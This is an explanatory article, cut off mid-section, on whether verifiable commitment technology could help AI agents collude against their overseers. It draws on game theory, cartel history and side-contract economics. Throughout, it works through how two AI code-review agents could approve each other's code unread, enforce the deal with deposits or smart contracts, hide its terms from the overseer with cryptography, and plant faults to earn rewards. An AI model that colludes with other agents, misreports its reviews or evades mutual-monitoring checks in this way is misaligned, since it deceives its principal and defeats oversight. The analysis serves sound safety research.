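# Could verifiable commitment technology help AI agents collude against their overseers?

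## What are verifiable commitments, and what is collusion against an overseer?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that plans steps towards a goal, acts through software tools and adjusts to the results. Companies have begun to run several agents on one job and to have one agent check another's work. These checks are useful only if the agents have not made a deal with each other. A verifiable commitment is a promise that lets the other party check for itself what the terms are and whether they are binding. Engineers are now building tools that let agents make such promises. These tools would help agents that have never met do honest business, but they might also help two agents keep a deal against the people they work for.

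Suppose a software company uses two AI agents, A and B. Each writes code and reviews the other's code before it goes into the product. An agent earns credit when its code passes review, and a smaller credit for each fault it reports in the other's code. If both approved everything unread, all their code would pass and each would earn more credit than if both had reviewed properly. The company would ship unchecked code, believing the agents had checked it.

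In this example, the company is the principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The overseer is whoever checks the agents' conduct. Here the company is also the overseer, though it has handed the daily checking to the agents themselves. In other cases the overseer may be a regulator or another AI system. An agent "gains" when it gets more of whatever its training or instructions lead it to pursue, which need not be money.

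### The game between the two checkers

In this example, both agents score 0 if they check each other's code honestly. An agent whose code is approved unread gains 3 points, and the agent that approves it loses 1 point, the credit it would have earned for reporting the faults. Two agents that approve each other's code unread therefore get 3 − 1 = 2 points each. The table lists A's points first.

| | B approves unread | B checks honestly |
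|---|---|---|
| A approves unread | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A checks honestly | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call a game with this ranking of payoffs a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they call the two moves "cooperate" and "defect". These names can mislead here because "cooperate" means cooperating with the other agent, not with the overseer. The overseer loses when both agents cooperate, and an agent that defects is doing its job.

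Whatever B does, A gets one point more by checking honestly (3 instead of 2 if B approves unread, 0 instead of −1 if B checks). The same holds for B. Both therefore check and get 0, although each would get 2 if both approved unread. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The company is protected because neither agent can rely on the other.

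Commitments matter when collusion benefits the agents jointly but each would do better by breaking the agreement. Some checking arrangements lack this conflict. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents who may accept each other's work only after receiving its complete log, while a limit on message length keeps the log from ever arriving. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict on the other's work is correct. If that work is right with probability *p*, accepting it unread earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*), so accepting scores higher whenever *p* exceeds one half, whatever the other agent does. Neither agent has a reason to cheat the other, so a binding agreement would add nothing.

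### What counts as collusion

In economics, collusion usually means that several actors together depart from a rule or norm to profit at someone else's expense. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines it in roughly this way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines it more broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The taxonomy distinguishes collusion from two other ways in which groups of agents fail. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to work together. In collusion, the agents cooperate successfully, but against someone else's wishes.

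Hammond and colleagues give several reasons not to apply the legal concept of collusion to AI systems unchanged. It may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading program. Lawyers distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they only watch and match each other's moves, and this distinction may be less clear for systems that communicate differently from humans. AI systems may also collude without having to overcome a temptation to compete, because they share a goal that their principals do not.

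Collusion can be defined as cooperation among agents that benefits them and defeats the purpose of those they serve or of the rules they work under. This definition doesn't require establishing what the agents intended. Experimenters use similar definitions. For example, Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, counts a round as collusive when both agents accept each other's work although neither could have received the evidence the rule requires.

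The definition leaves a difficulty that Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. Two agents that swap information and adjust to each other may be a good team or a conspiracy, depending on what the principal wanted or the rules required. In the code-review example, the recorded approvals would look the same if both agents had read every line and found nothing wrong.

### Rival firms, and a single principal

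Collusion among agents comes in two settings, and the overseer's position differs a good deal between them.

In one, the agents work for rival firms and the victims are customers. The standard case is pricing agents that hold prices above the competitive level. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Australia's Gradient Institute wrote for the country's industry department, points out that the firm running a colluding agent typically benefits. The firm therefore has little reason to stop the agent, and oversight falls to a competition authority or the marketplace operator.

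In the other setting, all the agents work for one principal and collude against it, as A and B would. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits groups of this kind. Several agents share a task, some of them form a coalition with its own aim, and the researchers measure how far the joint result falls below the best that full cooperation could achieve. A single principal governs every agent, so it can at least try to deny them outside accounts, cryptographic keys and private channels. No single firm can do that across a market, where rivals have ordinary commercial reasons to give their agents these things.

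Safety researchers also worry most directly about the single-principal setting. Hammond and colleagues observe that many promising methods for making AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating. Their examples include adversarial training, in which one system searches for another's failures, and scalable oversight, in which people, often helped by other AI systems, supervise work they could not fully check alone.

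### From a promise to a binding commitment

Before the first review, A could send B a message offering to approve B's code if B approves A's. A faces no penalty for sending the message or breaking the promise, so the payoffs in the table stay the same. If B believes the message and approves A's code without reading it, A still gets 3 by checking B's code and only 2 by keeping its promise.

Reputation works better if the agents meet again. If A cheats, it gains one point in that round but loses two in every later round in which B responds by checking honestly. For this to work, B has to be able to recognize A in later rounds. Reid and colleagues note that an agent can otherwise return under a new identity, and Idowu and colleagues note that operators can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. Even an agent with a lasting identity can build up trust and then defect when the stakes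 are highest, which Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal.

Hammond and colleagues say an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself so that it cannot go back, or would lose a lot by doing so. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. The simplest way to create such a loss is a deposit. Suppose A and B each deposit *d* points, and an agent permanently loses its deposit unless it approves the other's code. If its partner approves, an agent now gets 3 − *d* instead of 3 for checking honestly, and still gets 2 for approving. If its partner checks, it gets −*d* for checking and −1 for approving. Once *d* is greater than 1, approving is better in both cases, and mutual approval becomes the only equilibrium.

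The deposit only has to exceed the one point that an agent could gain by cheating its partner, however much damage the unchecked code may do to the company. Both agents get their deposits back if the deal holds.

### Four ways to make a commitment verifiable

A smart contract is a program that holds assets and pays them out by fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes it as agreement, escrow agent and court in one, which matters for parties that nobody can sue. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) show how a deposit would work in an honest transaction. An agent that takes on a job first puts a stake into escrow. The job counts as done unless the client challenges it within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or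 AI agents rules on it, and the contract then releases or confiscates the stake.

Such a contract can act only on facts that reach the blockchain. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, give the example of an agreement about a building, which might include terms about its appearance. Someone has to report on such things, and *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that a seller may bribe the evaluator who does. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) offers an alternative for some tasks. An agent booking a trip must attach a proof to each action, showing for instance that spending stays within 2,000 and that every hotel has a rating of at least 7. A small program checks the proofs, and the escrow pays out when the agent proves that it has met the goal. The parties have to trust the checking software and the accuracy of the description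 of the booking tools, but not the agent or each other. For A and B, getting the facts onto the blockchain may be only a small obstacle, because an approval is already a digital record and a contract could refer to it without any evidence of whether someone read the code.

A certificate is a signed statement about an agent's identity, code or properties that others can check. Chan and colleagues propose certificates that cover, for example, which tools an agent can use and what data it collects. Some would rely on hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change, as long as the hardware is secure. Through remote attestation, it sends someone elsewhere a signed report of which code is running. B could use this report to learn that A runs a reviewing program that always approves what B submits. A cannot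 cheat while that program runs. The operator can still switch the program off, and Chan and colleagues see this weakness in any commitment that works by altering the agent itself.

Cryptographers use the word "commitment" in a narrower sense. An agent publishes a scrambled version of a value, such as a price or a verdict. Nobody can read the value from it, and the agent cannot later reveal a different one. A zero-knowledge proof can then convince another party that the hidden value has some property without disclosing anything else. Reid and colleagues give the example of proving that an account holds sufficient funds without showing the balance. Such proofs can also show that a particular output came from a particular language model, and *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) cites two systems that do this, zkLLM and zkGPT. Committing to a value does not oblige anyone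 to act, so colluding agents would still need a deposit or something similar. But the cryptography would let each agent prove to the other that it had kept to the terms without revealing those terms to the overseer.

Agents that can read each other's source code can make verifiable commitments without a third party. Suppose that A and B each hand the reviewing to a program that reads the other's program, approves everything if the two are identical, and checks honestly if they are not. Both get 2, and an agent that swapped in a different program would drop to 0. This is a program equilibrium, a set of programs that can read one another and in which no player gains by replacing only its own. Hammond and colleagues see promise in this kind of mutual transparency but reported in February 2025 that it had yet to find practical applications. One obstacle is that a present-day agent's behavior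 depends mostly on billions of learned numbers, which another agent can copy and run much more easily than it can understand.

### Why researchers recommend these tools

People and states often miss agreements that would benefit everyone because no side can bind itself to its part. Chan and colleagues want commitment devices to help AI agents avoid this problem. Agents could fund public goods through assurance contracts, in which, as on Kickstarter, pledges are due only if enough others pledge. They could also agree to hold back from risky activities as long as others do the same. For example, agents that develop AI or run AI companies might commit not to build systems beyond certain capability thresholds without sufficient safeguards. Chan and colleagues expect smart contracts to be more useful for this in the short term than legal contracts or public pledges, since it is unclear how reliably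 language models respond to legal threats and social norms. They also expect companies to build commitment devices without being prompted, as companies already do with escrow services.

However, a price cartel also needs a pact of the form "we hold back if you hold back." Chan and colleagues acknowledge more generally that better cooperation between agents could come at the expense of those outside the coalition, such as people less able to use the technology. None of their five research questions about commitment devices directly addresses that danger.

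Hammond and colleagues go further and call the ability to make credible commitments dual-use. The dangers they describe are mainly threats, extortion and commitments too rigid to undo. They cite the Soviet Perimeter system, designed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer order one. They recommend limits on where agents may bind themselves, and they favour identifiers and reputation systems as sources of trust that are harder to use for coercion. Neither their chapter on commitment nor their chapter on collusion directly addresses whether a commitment device could also hold a collusive agreement together.

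The framework by Reid and colleagues follows a similar pattern. It recommends commitment devices, such as smart contracts, as a preventive control against deceptive bargaining, where one agent misleads or betrays another. It treats algorithmic collusion as a separate risk with its own controls: monitoring messages and reasoning, testing for agents that behave differently when they believe nobody is watching, and market-wide surveillance for prices that move together. These controls do not include limits on commitment devices. Yet in the code-review example, the company's code is checked only if an agent commits the kind of betrayal that such devices prevent.

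## Why are cartels unstable, and what does a binding agreement change?

A cartel is a group of rival firms that agree to keep prices up, usually by fixing the price, limiting how much each firm sells or dividing up the customers. Its members are in much the same position as agents A and B. They all gain if everyone keeps the agreement, but a member gains more if it is the only one to break it. Economists have studied cartels for decades, and some governments once kept registers of them, so there is a long record of how such agreements fare with and without enforcement.

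Members of a cartel have to agree on terms, notice when one of them cheats, punish the cheater, and withstand both the authorities and outside firms, including those that enter the market because the cartel has made it profitable. A binding agreement helps mainly with punishment, so how much it adds depends on how often cartels fail, or never start, because their members can't reliably punish cheating.

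### Noticing a secret price cut

A firm that openly undercuts a cartel gains little, because the other members match its price. A secret discount is more tempting, and Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that enforcing a cartel consists mostly of detecting such discounts, because a cheat loses its advantage once the others know. If members detect discounts slowly, they have to set a price only a little above the competitive one, so that cheating gains little, or limit the agreement to the part of the market they can monitor.

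Discounts are harder to hide when a firm gives them to many customers. If a rival hears of each discount with probability *p*, it hears of at least one out of *n* with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, a firm that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of exposure, and with 1,000 customers exposure is almost certain. A discount to one very large customer might win as much business with only a 1% chance of exposure. Stigler therefore expected cartels to be more stable when selling to many small buyers than to a few large ones.

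He also expected cartels to do well against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every member then sees what the others bid. A company that showed all its agents every reviewer's verdict would likewise let A and B see each other's verdicts.

When cartel members cannot see each other's prices, they have to look for cheating in where customers go, but customers also switch suppliers for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may have had bad luck, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 should suspect the die. Stigler worked out how much business a cheat could take before its rivals suspected more than chance. With ten firms, 100 customers and a 90% chance that a customer stays with its usual supplier, a firm could raise its sales by about 5% at the expense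 of each rival, or about 50% in all. If the other nine firms pooled their records, the limit would fall to about 29%, but one of the firms supplying the records may be the cheat.

Stigler tested the theory on advertising rates, company profits and steel prices, and judged the results fairly favorable but not strong support.

Cartel members can also choose terms that make cheating easier to notice or less profitable. Stigler thought fixed market shares were probably the best choice. If a firm that sells more than its share has to compensate the others, it gains nothing by cutting its price. But payments between rivals and suspiciously steady shares give the authorities evidence of collusion.

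### When the threat of losing the deal is enough

Detecting cheating helps a cartel only if its members can respond. The simplest response is to stop colluding for good at the first sign of cheating. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) traces this strategy to the economist James Friedman.

Whether this threat works depends on how much the members care about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today, between 0 and 1, of one point in the next round. It is lower if an agent is impatient or if there may be no next round. An agent that is perfectly patient but has an 80% chance of meeting its partner again has a δ of 0.8.

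Let *R* be what an agent gets per round when both collude, *T* what it gets by cheating a partner that colludes, and *P* what it gets when neither colludes. In the code-review game, these are 2, 3 and 0. An agent that always colludes gets *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + …, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round. Colluding is at least as good if

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

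With the payoffs above, δ must be at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or 1/3. So a patient agent needs only a one-in-three chance of meeting its partner again, provided the partner notices cheating at once.

If the partner takes *k* rounds to notice, the cheater collects *T* in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). For five rounds, δ has to be at least the fifth root of 1/3, about 0.80, and for 20 rounds, about 0.95. Slow detection can therefore break up a cartel whose members would be patient enough if cheating were noticed sooner.

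In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a study of how long cartels last, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) write the discount factor as e^(−*r*τ), where *r* is the interest rate and τ is the time between rounds. Software agents may deal with each other every few minutes, which is too short a time for interest to matter much. Their discount factor would depend mostly on whether they expect to meet again and can recognize each other when they do.

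A high enough δ makes collusion possible but not certain. If A expects B to check honestly in every round, A's best reply is to do the same, so honest checking remains an equilibrium. To collude, the agents still need a shared expectation that they will. The threat also fails if both know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by checking honestly in that round, so both do. Since they will check honestly in the last round whatever happens before it, they also check honestly in the second-to-last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

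### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Friedman's version assumes that members can tell when someone has cheated. Green and Porter studied firms that see only the market price, which falls if a member produces too much but also if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel.

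In this model no firm ever cheats, so weak demand sets off every price war. The firms know this but go through with each price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if a low price had no consequences. Green and Porter therefore warned against reading repeated price wars as a sign that firms keep trying and failing to form a cartel, since the wars may be holding a working cartel together.

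False alarms would also cost A and B something. Suppose that neither agent can see the other's verdicts, only whether the company delays the day's release. It does so on 10% of days when both agents approve everything and on 50% of days when one of them checks honestly. Both have a discount factor of 0.9. After any delay, they check honestly for *k* rounds, scoring 0, before they go back to approving everything. With *f* as the chance of a false alarm, Green and Porter's formula gives the value of the deal to each agent as

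*V* = 2/(1 − δ + *f*(δ − δᵏ⁺¹)).

Without false alarms, the deal would be worth 20 points. Cheating gains an agent one point but raises the chance of a delay by 40 percentage points. If the punishment lasts one round, the cheating agent loses an average of 0.66 points from that extra risk, which is too little to deter it. A two-round punishment raises the average loss to 1.17 points, which is enough. The deal is then worth about 17.1 points, because the agents lose about 15% of its value to punishments triggered when neither has cheated.

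### What a deposit changes

Once A and B have each put down a deposit of more than one point, each does better by approving, whatever the other does. The deal now holds even if they meet only once or know which round is the last. They also don't need to reach a shared expectation, because honest checking is no longer an equilibrium.

The contract must take effect only once both agents have paid their deposits. If only A had a deposit at stake, B could check honestly and collect 3 points while A approved and got −1. An escrow service or a smart contract can prevent this by returning the first deposit if the second never arrives.

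A deposit doesn't make cheating easier to notice. If B takes five rounds to discover the cheating, A may have gained five points by then, so the deposit must be more than five points and stay locked until B finds out. The table shows what each method requires. Its last column assumes a patient agent; an impatient one would have to deposit more.

| Rounds before the partner notices | Lowest δ at which the threat of ending the deal works | Deposit that deters cheating on its own |
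|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | more than 1 point |
| 5 | 0.80 | more than 5 points |
| 20 | 0.95 | more than 20 points |

A deposit doesn't help much with false alarms either. Suppose again that A and B see only whether the release is delayed. A delay doesn't show which of them cheated, so both would have to forfeit a deposit to a third party. Since cheating raises the chance of a delay by 40 percentage points, the deposit has to exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5 points. With false alarms on 10% of days, each agent then loses an average of 0.25 points a round. That leaves 1.75 points a round, or 17.5 in total, only slightly more than the 17.1 they could get without a deposit.

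The result changes if the evidence shows which agent cheated, because the forfeited deposit can then go to the other agent. A false alarm only moves points from one agent to the other, so on average neither loses anything and the deal is worth the full 20 points again. In this example, a record of who gave which verdict helps the colluding agents much more than a larger deposit would.

A deposit handles punishment, one of the four tasks, if the agents can put up enough and someone reliable holds it. It makes agreement easier because the parties don't have to trust each other, but they now need terms that an escrow agent or a program can apply. The agents still have to notice cheating and prove it to whoever holds the deposits.

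Outsiders also remain a problem, because a deposit binds only those who pay it. If the company added a third agent that checked all the code honestly, A and B could keep their agreement and still gain nothing from it. A written contract with money attached may also be the kind of evidence that Stigler thought exposed cartels.

### Legal cartels in Finland and Austria

Some countries used to let firms register their cartels, and the records show what colluding firms write down when they don't need to hide it. *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018; published in *The Economic Journal* in 2019) studied 898 Finnish cartels registered between 1959 and 1990. Of the manufacturing cartels, 53% only divided the market, for example by product or territory, and these often had just two members. It is fairly easy to spot a firm selling in its partner's territory, so the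 popularity of these agreements fits Stigler's view that firms choose terms they can police.

An earlier version of the paper looked more closely at 109 manufacturing cartels and recorded 18 types of clause. The three economists report on VoxEU that 52% of these contracts had at least one clause on members' incentives to comply, such as monitoring, fines or expulsion. The plywood cartel, for example, required its members to report sales, deliveries and production twice a month and to have an auditor certify the reports twice a year.

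These contracts were legal, but Hyytinen and colleagues conclude that the cartels mostly had to police themselves, because nobody could be sure that a court would enforce the agreements. Former officials remembered only one case, from the early 1980s, in which a court awarded damages. According to the head of the competition authority, that case led to a 1988 law that made penalties in cartel contracts void. So a firm that sued a fellow member risked ending legal protection for every cartel. Several contracts sent disputes to private arbitration, but the proceedings were confidential and nobody knows how often firms used them.

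The Finnish record therefore shows how durable and widespread cartels can become without reliable courts when the authorities leave them alone, but not what happens when colluding firms can bind themselves. *Shadow business* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of a related study by the same three economists, reports their estimates that an existing cartel had an 80–90% chance of surviving another year and that, by the end of the 1980s, more than 90% of Finnish manufacturing firms belonged to some kind of cartel.

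The Austrian evidence comes closer to a test. *Registered cartels in Austria* (Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues, 2017) examines 80 agreements between competitors from after 1973. Registration made an agreement legally binding, so members could enforce it in court or through the fines and arbitration it provided for. Hyytinen and colleagues compare how often certain clauses appeared in Austrian agreements and in 108 of their Finnish manufacturing cartels.

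| Clause | Finland (courts unreliable) | Austria (contracts binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or exchange of information | 24% | 58% |
| Fines | 15% | 64% |
| Expulsion | 27% | 38% |
| Settling disputes | 62% | 80% |

One explanation is that firms write down a fine only if they expect to collect it. But nearly half of the Austrian contracts set quotas, compared with about one in six Finnish manufacturing cartels. Finnish quota cartels were also much more likely than price cartels to provide for monitoring and fines. The difference in the table may therefore be due as much to the type of cartel as to the courts.

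The Austrian cartels still had to monitor members and settle disputes once their agreements were binding. Sixty-six of the 80 cartels had some system for reporting, and 62 had an arbitration panel. Fink and colleagues suggest that members wrote their own penalties to avoid slow and expensive court cases. Many cartels also agreed to compensate members that sold less than their quota, which let them treat members differently instead of starting a price war that hurt everyone.

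Sixteen of the contracts required a deposit, usually a bill of exchange, which is a written promise to pay. In nine of them the bill was blank, so the amount at stake had no limit. These nine are the closest historical parallel to agents that lock up a large stake. However, sixteen cartels are too few to show whether deposits made agreements last longer. Fines were mostly small. Among the cartels that only fixed prices, the median maximum fine was a little over €5,000 in 2014 money, and Fink and colleagues doubt that fines of this size did much to make members comply.

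The Austrian cartels lasted 14.3 years on average, and the true figure is higher because the records omit the early years of most of them. Their median life was about two years longer than that of the Finnish cartels, but Fink and colleagues think the gap may reflect a difference in which cartels ended up in the data. Austria was also unusual because a commission of business and labor representatives approved price increases, so firms often had a ready-made price to agree on and needed the cartel mainly to stop members from undercutting it. At most, the comparison suggests that binding contracts help a cartel that is already legal last somewhat longer.

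### How illegal cartels end

Illegal cartels can't enforce their agreements in court and have to hide, yet many last for years. Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7, and just under 10% lasted two years or less.

Almost 80% of the cartels ended when the authorities stepped in. About one-sixth had already broken up because of cheating or competition from outsiders, and only six ended mainly because of cheating. One of these six, which sold the pesticide aluminum phosphide, collapsed after 11 months when a producer charged far less than the agreed price. The vitamin B6 cartel collapsed because of competition from Chinese producers outside it, who raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. A deposit among the cartel's members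 could not have stopped those producers.

These causes are hard to separate, because a member can report the cartel to the authorities in return for leniency. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, confessed to a cartel in methionine, an additive for animal feed. By then that cartel had little effect on prices, because the American producer Monsanto had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not confess to a second cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. Some of the cartels counted as ended by the authorities had probably already stopped being worth keeping.

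Cartels that compensated members for unexpected shifts in sales were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Levenstein and Suslow comment that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Retaliation may not have caused the collapses, since cartels in trouble have more cheating to punish. But the pattern fits the idea that a punishment works best when the threat alone deters cheating, as with a deposit so large that no member will risk losing it.

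Some evidence also suggests that patience matters, as the formula for the discount factor implies. Cartels with a member close to bankruptcy were more likely to fail. Market interest rates made no difference among the 81 international cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* found more breakups when real interest rates were high, among over 500 cartels that the United States prosecuted between 1961 and 2013.

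Enforceable contracts did not make cartels permanent. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* notes that before most countries banned price-fixing, national courts might enforce a cartel's contract. Most cartels of that time still ended through wars, quarrels over market shares and similar causes. A deposit can hold members to an existing division of the market, but they still have to agree on a new one when conditions change.

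Only six of the 81 cartels ended mainly because of cheating, so a deposit might have saved very few of them. But this sample contains only cartels that formed and that the authorities later caught. Levenstein and Suslow point out that it probably misses many that fell apart quickly, and it cannot include firms that never made a deal because they didn't trust each other. A deposit could make the most difference in those cases, and we cannot tell from records of convicted cartels how common they are.

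## How can a binding side deal defeat an overseer who has agents check one another?

A principal whose agents collude has more options than a cartel's customers, who mostly have to pay its prices or go elsewhere. The principal sets the agents' pay, decides who checks whom, and can change both. Economists call an agreement between agents that leaves out their principal a side contract. Since the 1980s they have studied how a principal can make side contracts unattractive, and their answers depend heavily on how well the agents can enforce these contracts.

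### Bribing the supervisor

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied a principal who employs a worker and a supervisor who monitors the worker. In his example, the worker makes parts and the supervisor, an engineer, tests a sample of them for faults. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived.

If the worker and the engineer can't pay each other in secret, the principal can get the truth cheaply. It pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer has no reason to lie, and it pays the worker less when the engineer finds more faults. If they can pay each other in secret, the worker can offer the engineer part of the pay it would otherwise lose, and the engineer then reports fewer faults. Tying the engineer's pay to the report doesn't help, because the two choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split the money. The principal learns nothing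 however much it pays, so it does better not to hire an engineer.

The result is this stark because the engineer can always understate the faults and the principal never sees the quality of the parts. In Tirole's 1986 version of the model, the supervisor sometimes finds evidence that it can hide but not forge. The principal can then outbid the worker. If the evidence would cost the worker 10, the worker will pay up to 10 to hide it, so the principal must offer the supervisor 10 for handing it over.

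The same reasoning applies to A and B. If the company raised the credit for reporting a fault from 1 point to more than the 3 points an author gains from an unread approval, the two agents would lose by approving each other's code, and no side contract could make the deal worthwhile. But rewards for evidence work best when agents can't manufacture it, and these agents could. Each reported fault would earn the reviewer more than the author lost, so the agents might start planting faults for each other to find.

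A side deal can also prevent evidence from being collected, as when a reviewer agrees to approve code without reading it. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model by letting the worker pay the supervisor not to monitor. They find that the principal can ignore such deals if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost.

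### How much of a bribe gets through

A bribe may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the worker, because the supervisor may have to take favors instead of cash, hide the money, or worry that the worker won't pay. Economists call this loss "friction" and often treat it as a fixed share of the bribe. If the worker has 10 at stake and half of any bribe is lost, the supervisor can get at most 5 for keeping quiet, so a reward of 5 for reporting deters collusion. If only a tenth is lost, the reward has to be 9.

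The principal has to pay this reward every time the evidence turns up, even if nobody offers a bribe. If the evidence turns up in one case out of five, the average cost of the reward rises from 1 to 1.8 per case as the loss falls from a half to a tenth. At some point the principal might decide that supervision is no longer worth paying for. Less friction can therefore hurt the principal even if no collusion occurs.

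Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (1998) showed that the loss need not be a fixed share, since in their model it depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervisor's information is and how much the supervisor dislikes risk. In *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion* (2005), they point out that a model that assumes a fixed share can be misleading when something else in the organization changes, because the share may change too. The loss can also affect which rules a principal should choose. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) found that the better of two pricing rules for a regulated industry depends partly on how much collusion wastes.

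Smart contracts could remove much of this friction. A program that already holds the bribe leaves no doubt about payment, and a digital transfer loses little value on the way. Colluders would still have to keep the deal secret, which may be hard on a public ledger.

Most of this theory also assumes that side contracts hold. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, notes that Tirole assumes the supervisor and the worker can write any side contract at no cost, as long as it depends only on things they both observe. Human colluders can rarely take a broken bribe agreement to court, so they rely on trust, group norms and the prospect of future favors. Tirole argued that long relationships help people enforce such deals, which he saw as one reason organizations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Rotating AI agents might likewise weaken collusion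 based on trust, but it would do little against collusion secured by a deposit, which can bind strangers who meet only once.

In *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009), Baliga and Sjöström assume that agents can enforce a side contract as well as the principal can enforce the main one. Each contract has an incorruptible judge, which they note may be a computer program. They suspect that in practice colluders would have more trouble finding an honest judge than the principal would. A blockchain removes most of that disadvantage, because it runs the colluders' program as faithfully as the principal's.

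### When side contracts help the principal

Side contracts can also make agents work better. Itoh describes a 1990 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which he extended to a more general setting. Two agents work on separate tasks. The principal sees only their output, which depends on effort and luck, but each agent can see exactly how hard the other works.

Paying agents by output exposes them to luck, and agents who dislike risk want compensation for that. Suppose the two agents are identical and ρ is the correlation between their luck, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). If the agents can't make deals, the principal can pay each one by how well it does compared with the other, which cancels part of the effect of shared luck on their pay. The variance of each agent's pay then falls to 1 − ρ² times what it would be if pay depended only on the agent's own output.

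If the agents can make binding side deals, the principal can let them share their pay equally. Sharing would normally tempt each of them to slack off, but here they can see each other's effort and hold each other to an agreed level. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' luck, sharing reduces the variance in their pay to (1 + ρ)/2 of the original, while comparing the agents reduces it to 1 − ρ². Sharing therefore reduces the variance more when ρ is below one half, and halves it when their luck is unrelated. When ρ is 0.8, the principal does better to forbid side deals, because comparing the agents cuts the variance to 36% and sharing cuts it only to 90%.

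Agents in this model can raise their pay only by producing more, whereas agents in Tirole's can raise it by changing what one of them tells the principal about the other. Side contracts are therefore much more dangerous when the principal relies on agents' reports about each other, as the company does with A and B.

The favorable result may not apply to AI agents. Itoh acknowledges that if agents couldn't make side contracts, the principal could ask each of them how hard the other had worked. A well-designed scheme could then achieve the best possible outcome, leaving side contracts nothing to improve. He sets this scheme aside because effort is often hard to describe in a formal contract, but that reason may be weaker for AI agents, whose operators can record every action. The benefit of side contracts also comes from spreading risk, and it isn't clear that an AI agent dislikes risk the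 way a salaried worker does.

### A client that compares two answers

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, found that a principal with no honest supervisor available can easily deter collusion by adding a second supervisor and putting the two in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, built a similar scheme from smart contracts, showed how another smart contract could defeat it, and proposed a remedy.

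A client wants to outsource a computation to the cloud but can't check the answer itself. Proving cryptographically that the answer was right would typically have taken a thousand to a billion times as much computing as the job itself. Hiring three or more providers would probably have cost more than running the job in-house. The client therefore hires two and compares their answers, which works unless both send the same made-up answer.

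Under the Prisoner's contract, the client offers each provider a wage *w* of 10 for an answer that costs the provider *c* = 6 to compute. Each provider puts down a deposit *d* of 40. If the answers match, the client pays both wages and returns both deposits. If they differ, a trusted referee repeats the computation for a fee *ch* of 25, and any provider that sent a wrong answer loses its deposit. If the other provider was honest, it gets its wage, its own deposit and the 15 left from the cheater's deposit after the referee's fee.

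One provider, the leader, might propose cheating to the other, the follower. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower computes the answer | Follower sends the made-up answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leader computes the answer | 4, 4 | 19, −40 |
| Leader sends the made-up answer | −40, 19 | 10, 10 |

Cheating together pays each provider 10, compared with 4 for honest work. But a provider that expects the other to cheat can compute the real answer and collect 10 + 15 − 6 = 19. Betrayal pays more than joint cheating when *w* − *c* + *d* − *ch* > *w*, or *d* > *c* + *ch*, which here means the deposit must exceed 31. Both providers then compute honestly, and neither trusts an invitation to cheat, because the other would profit by betraying it.

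Dong and colleagues prove that this is the only sequential equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which every move must also be the player's best choice when it is made. The threat of calling a referee deters the providers from cheating, so the client never needs to call one.

### The colluders write their own contract

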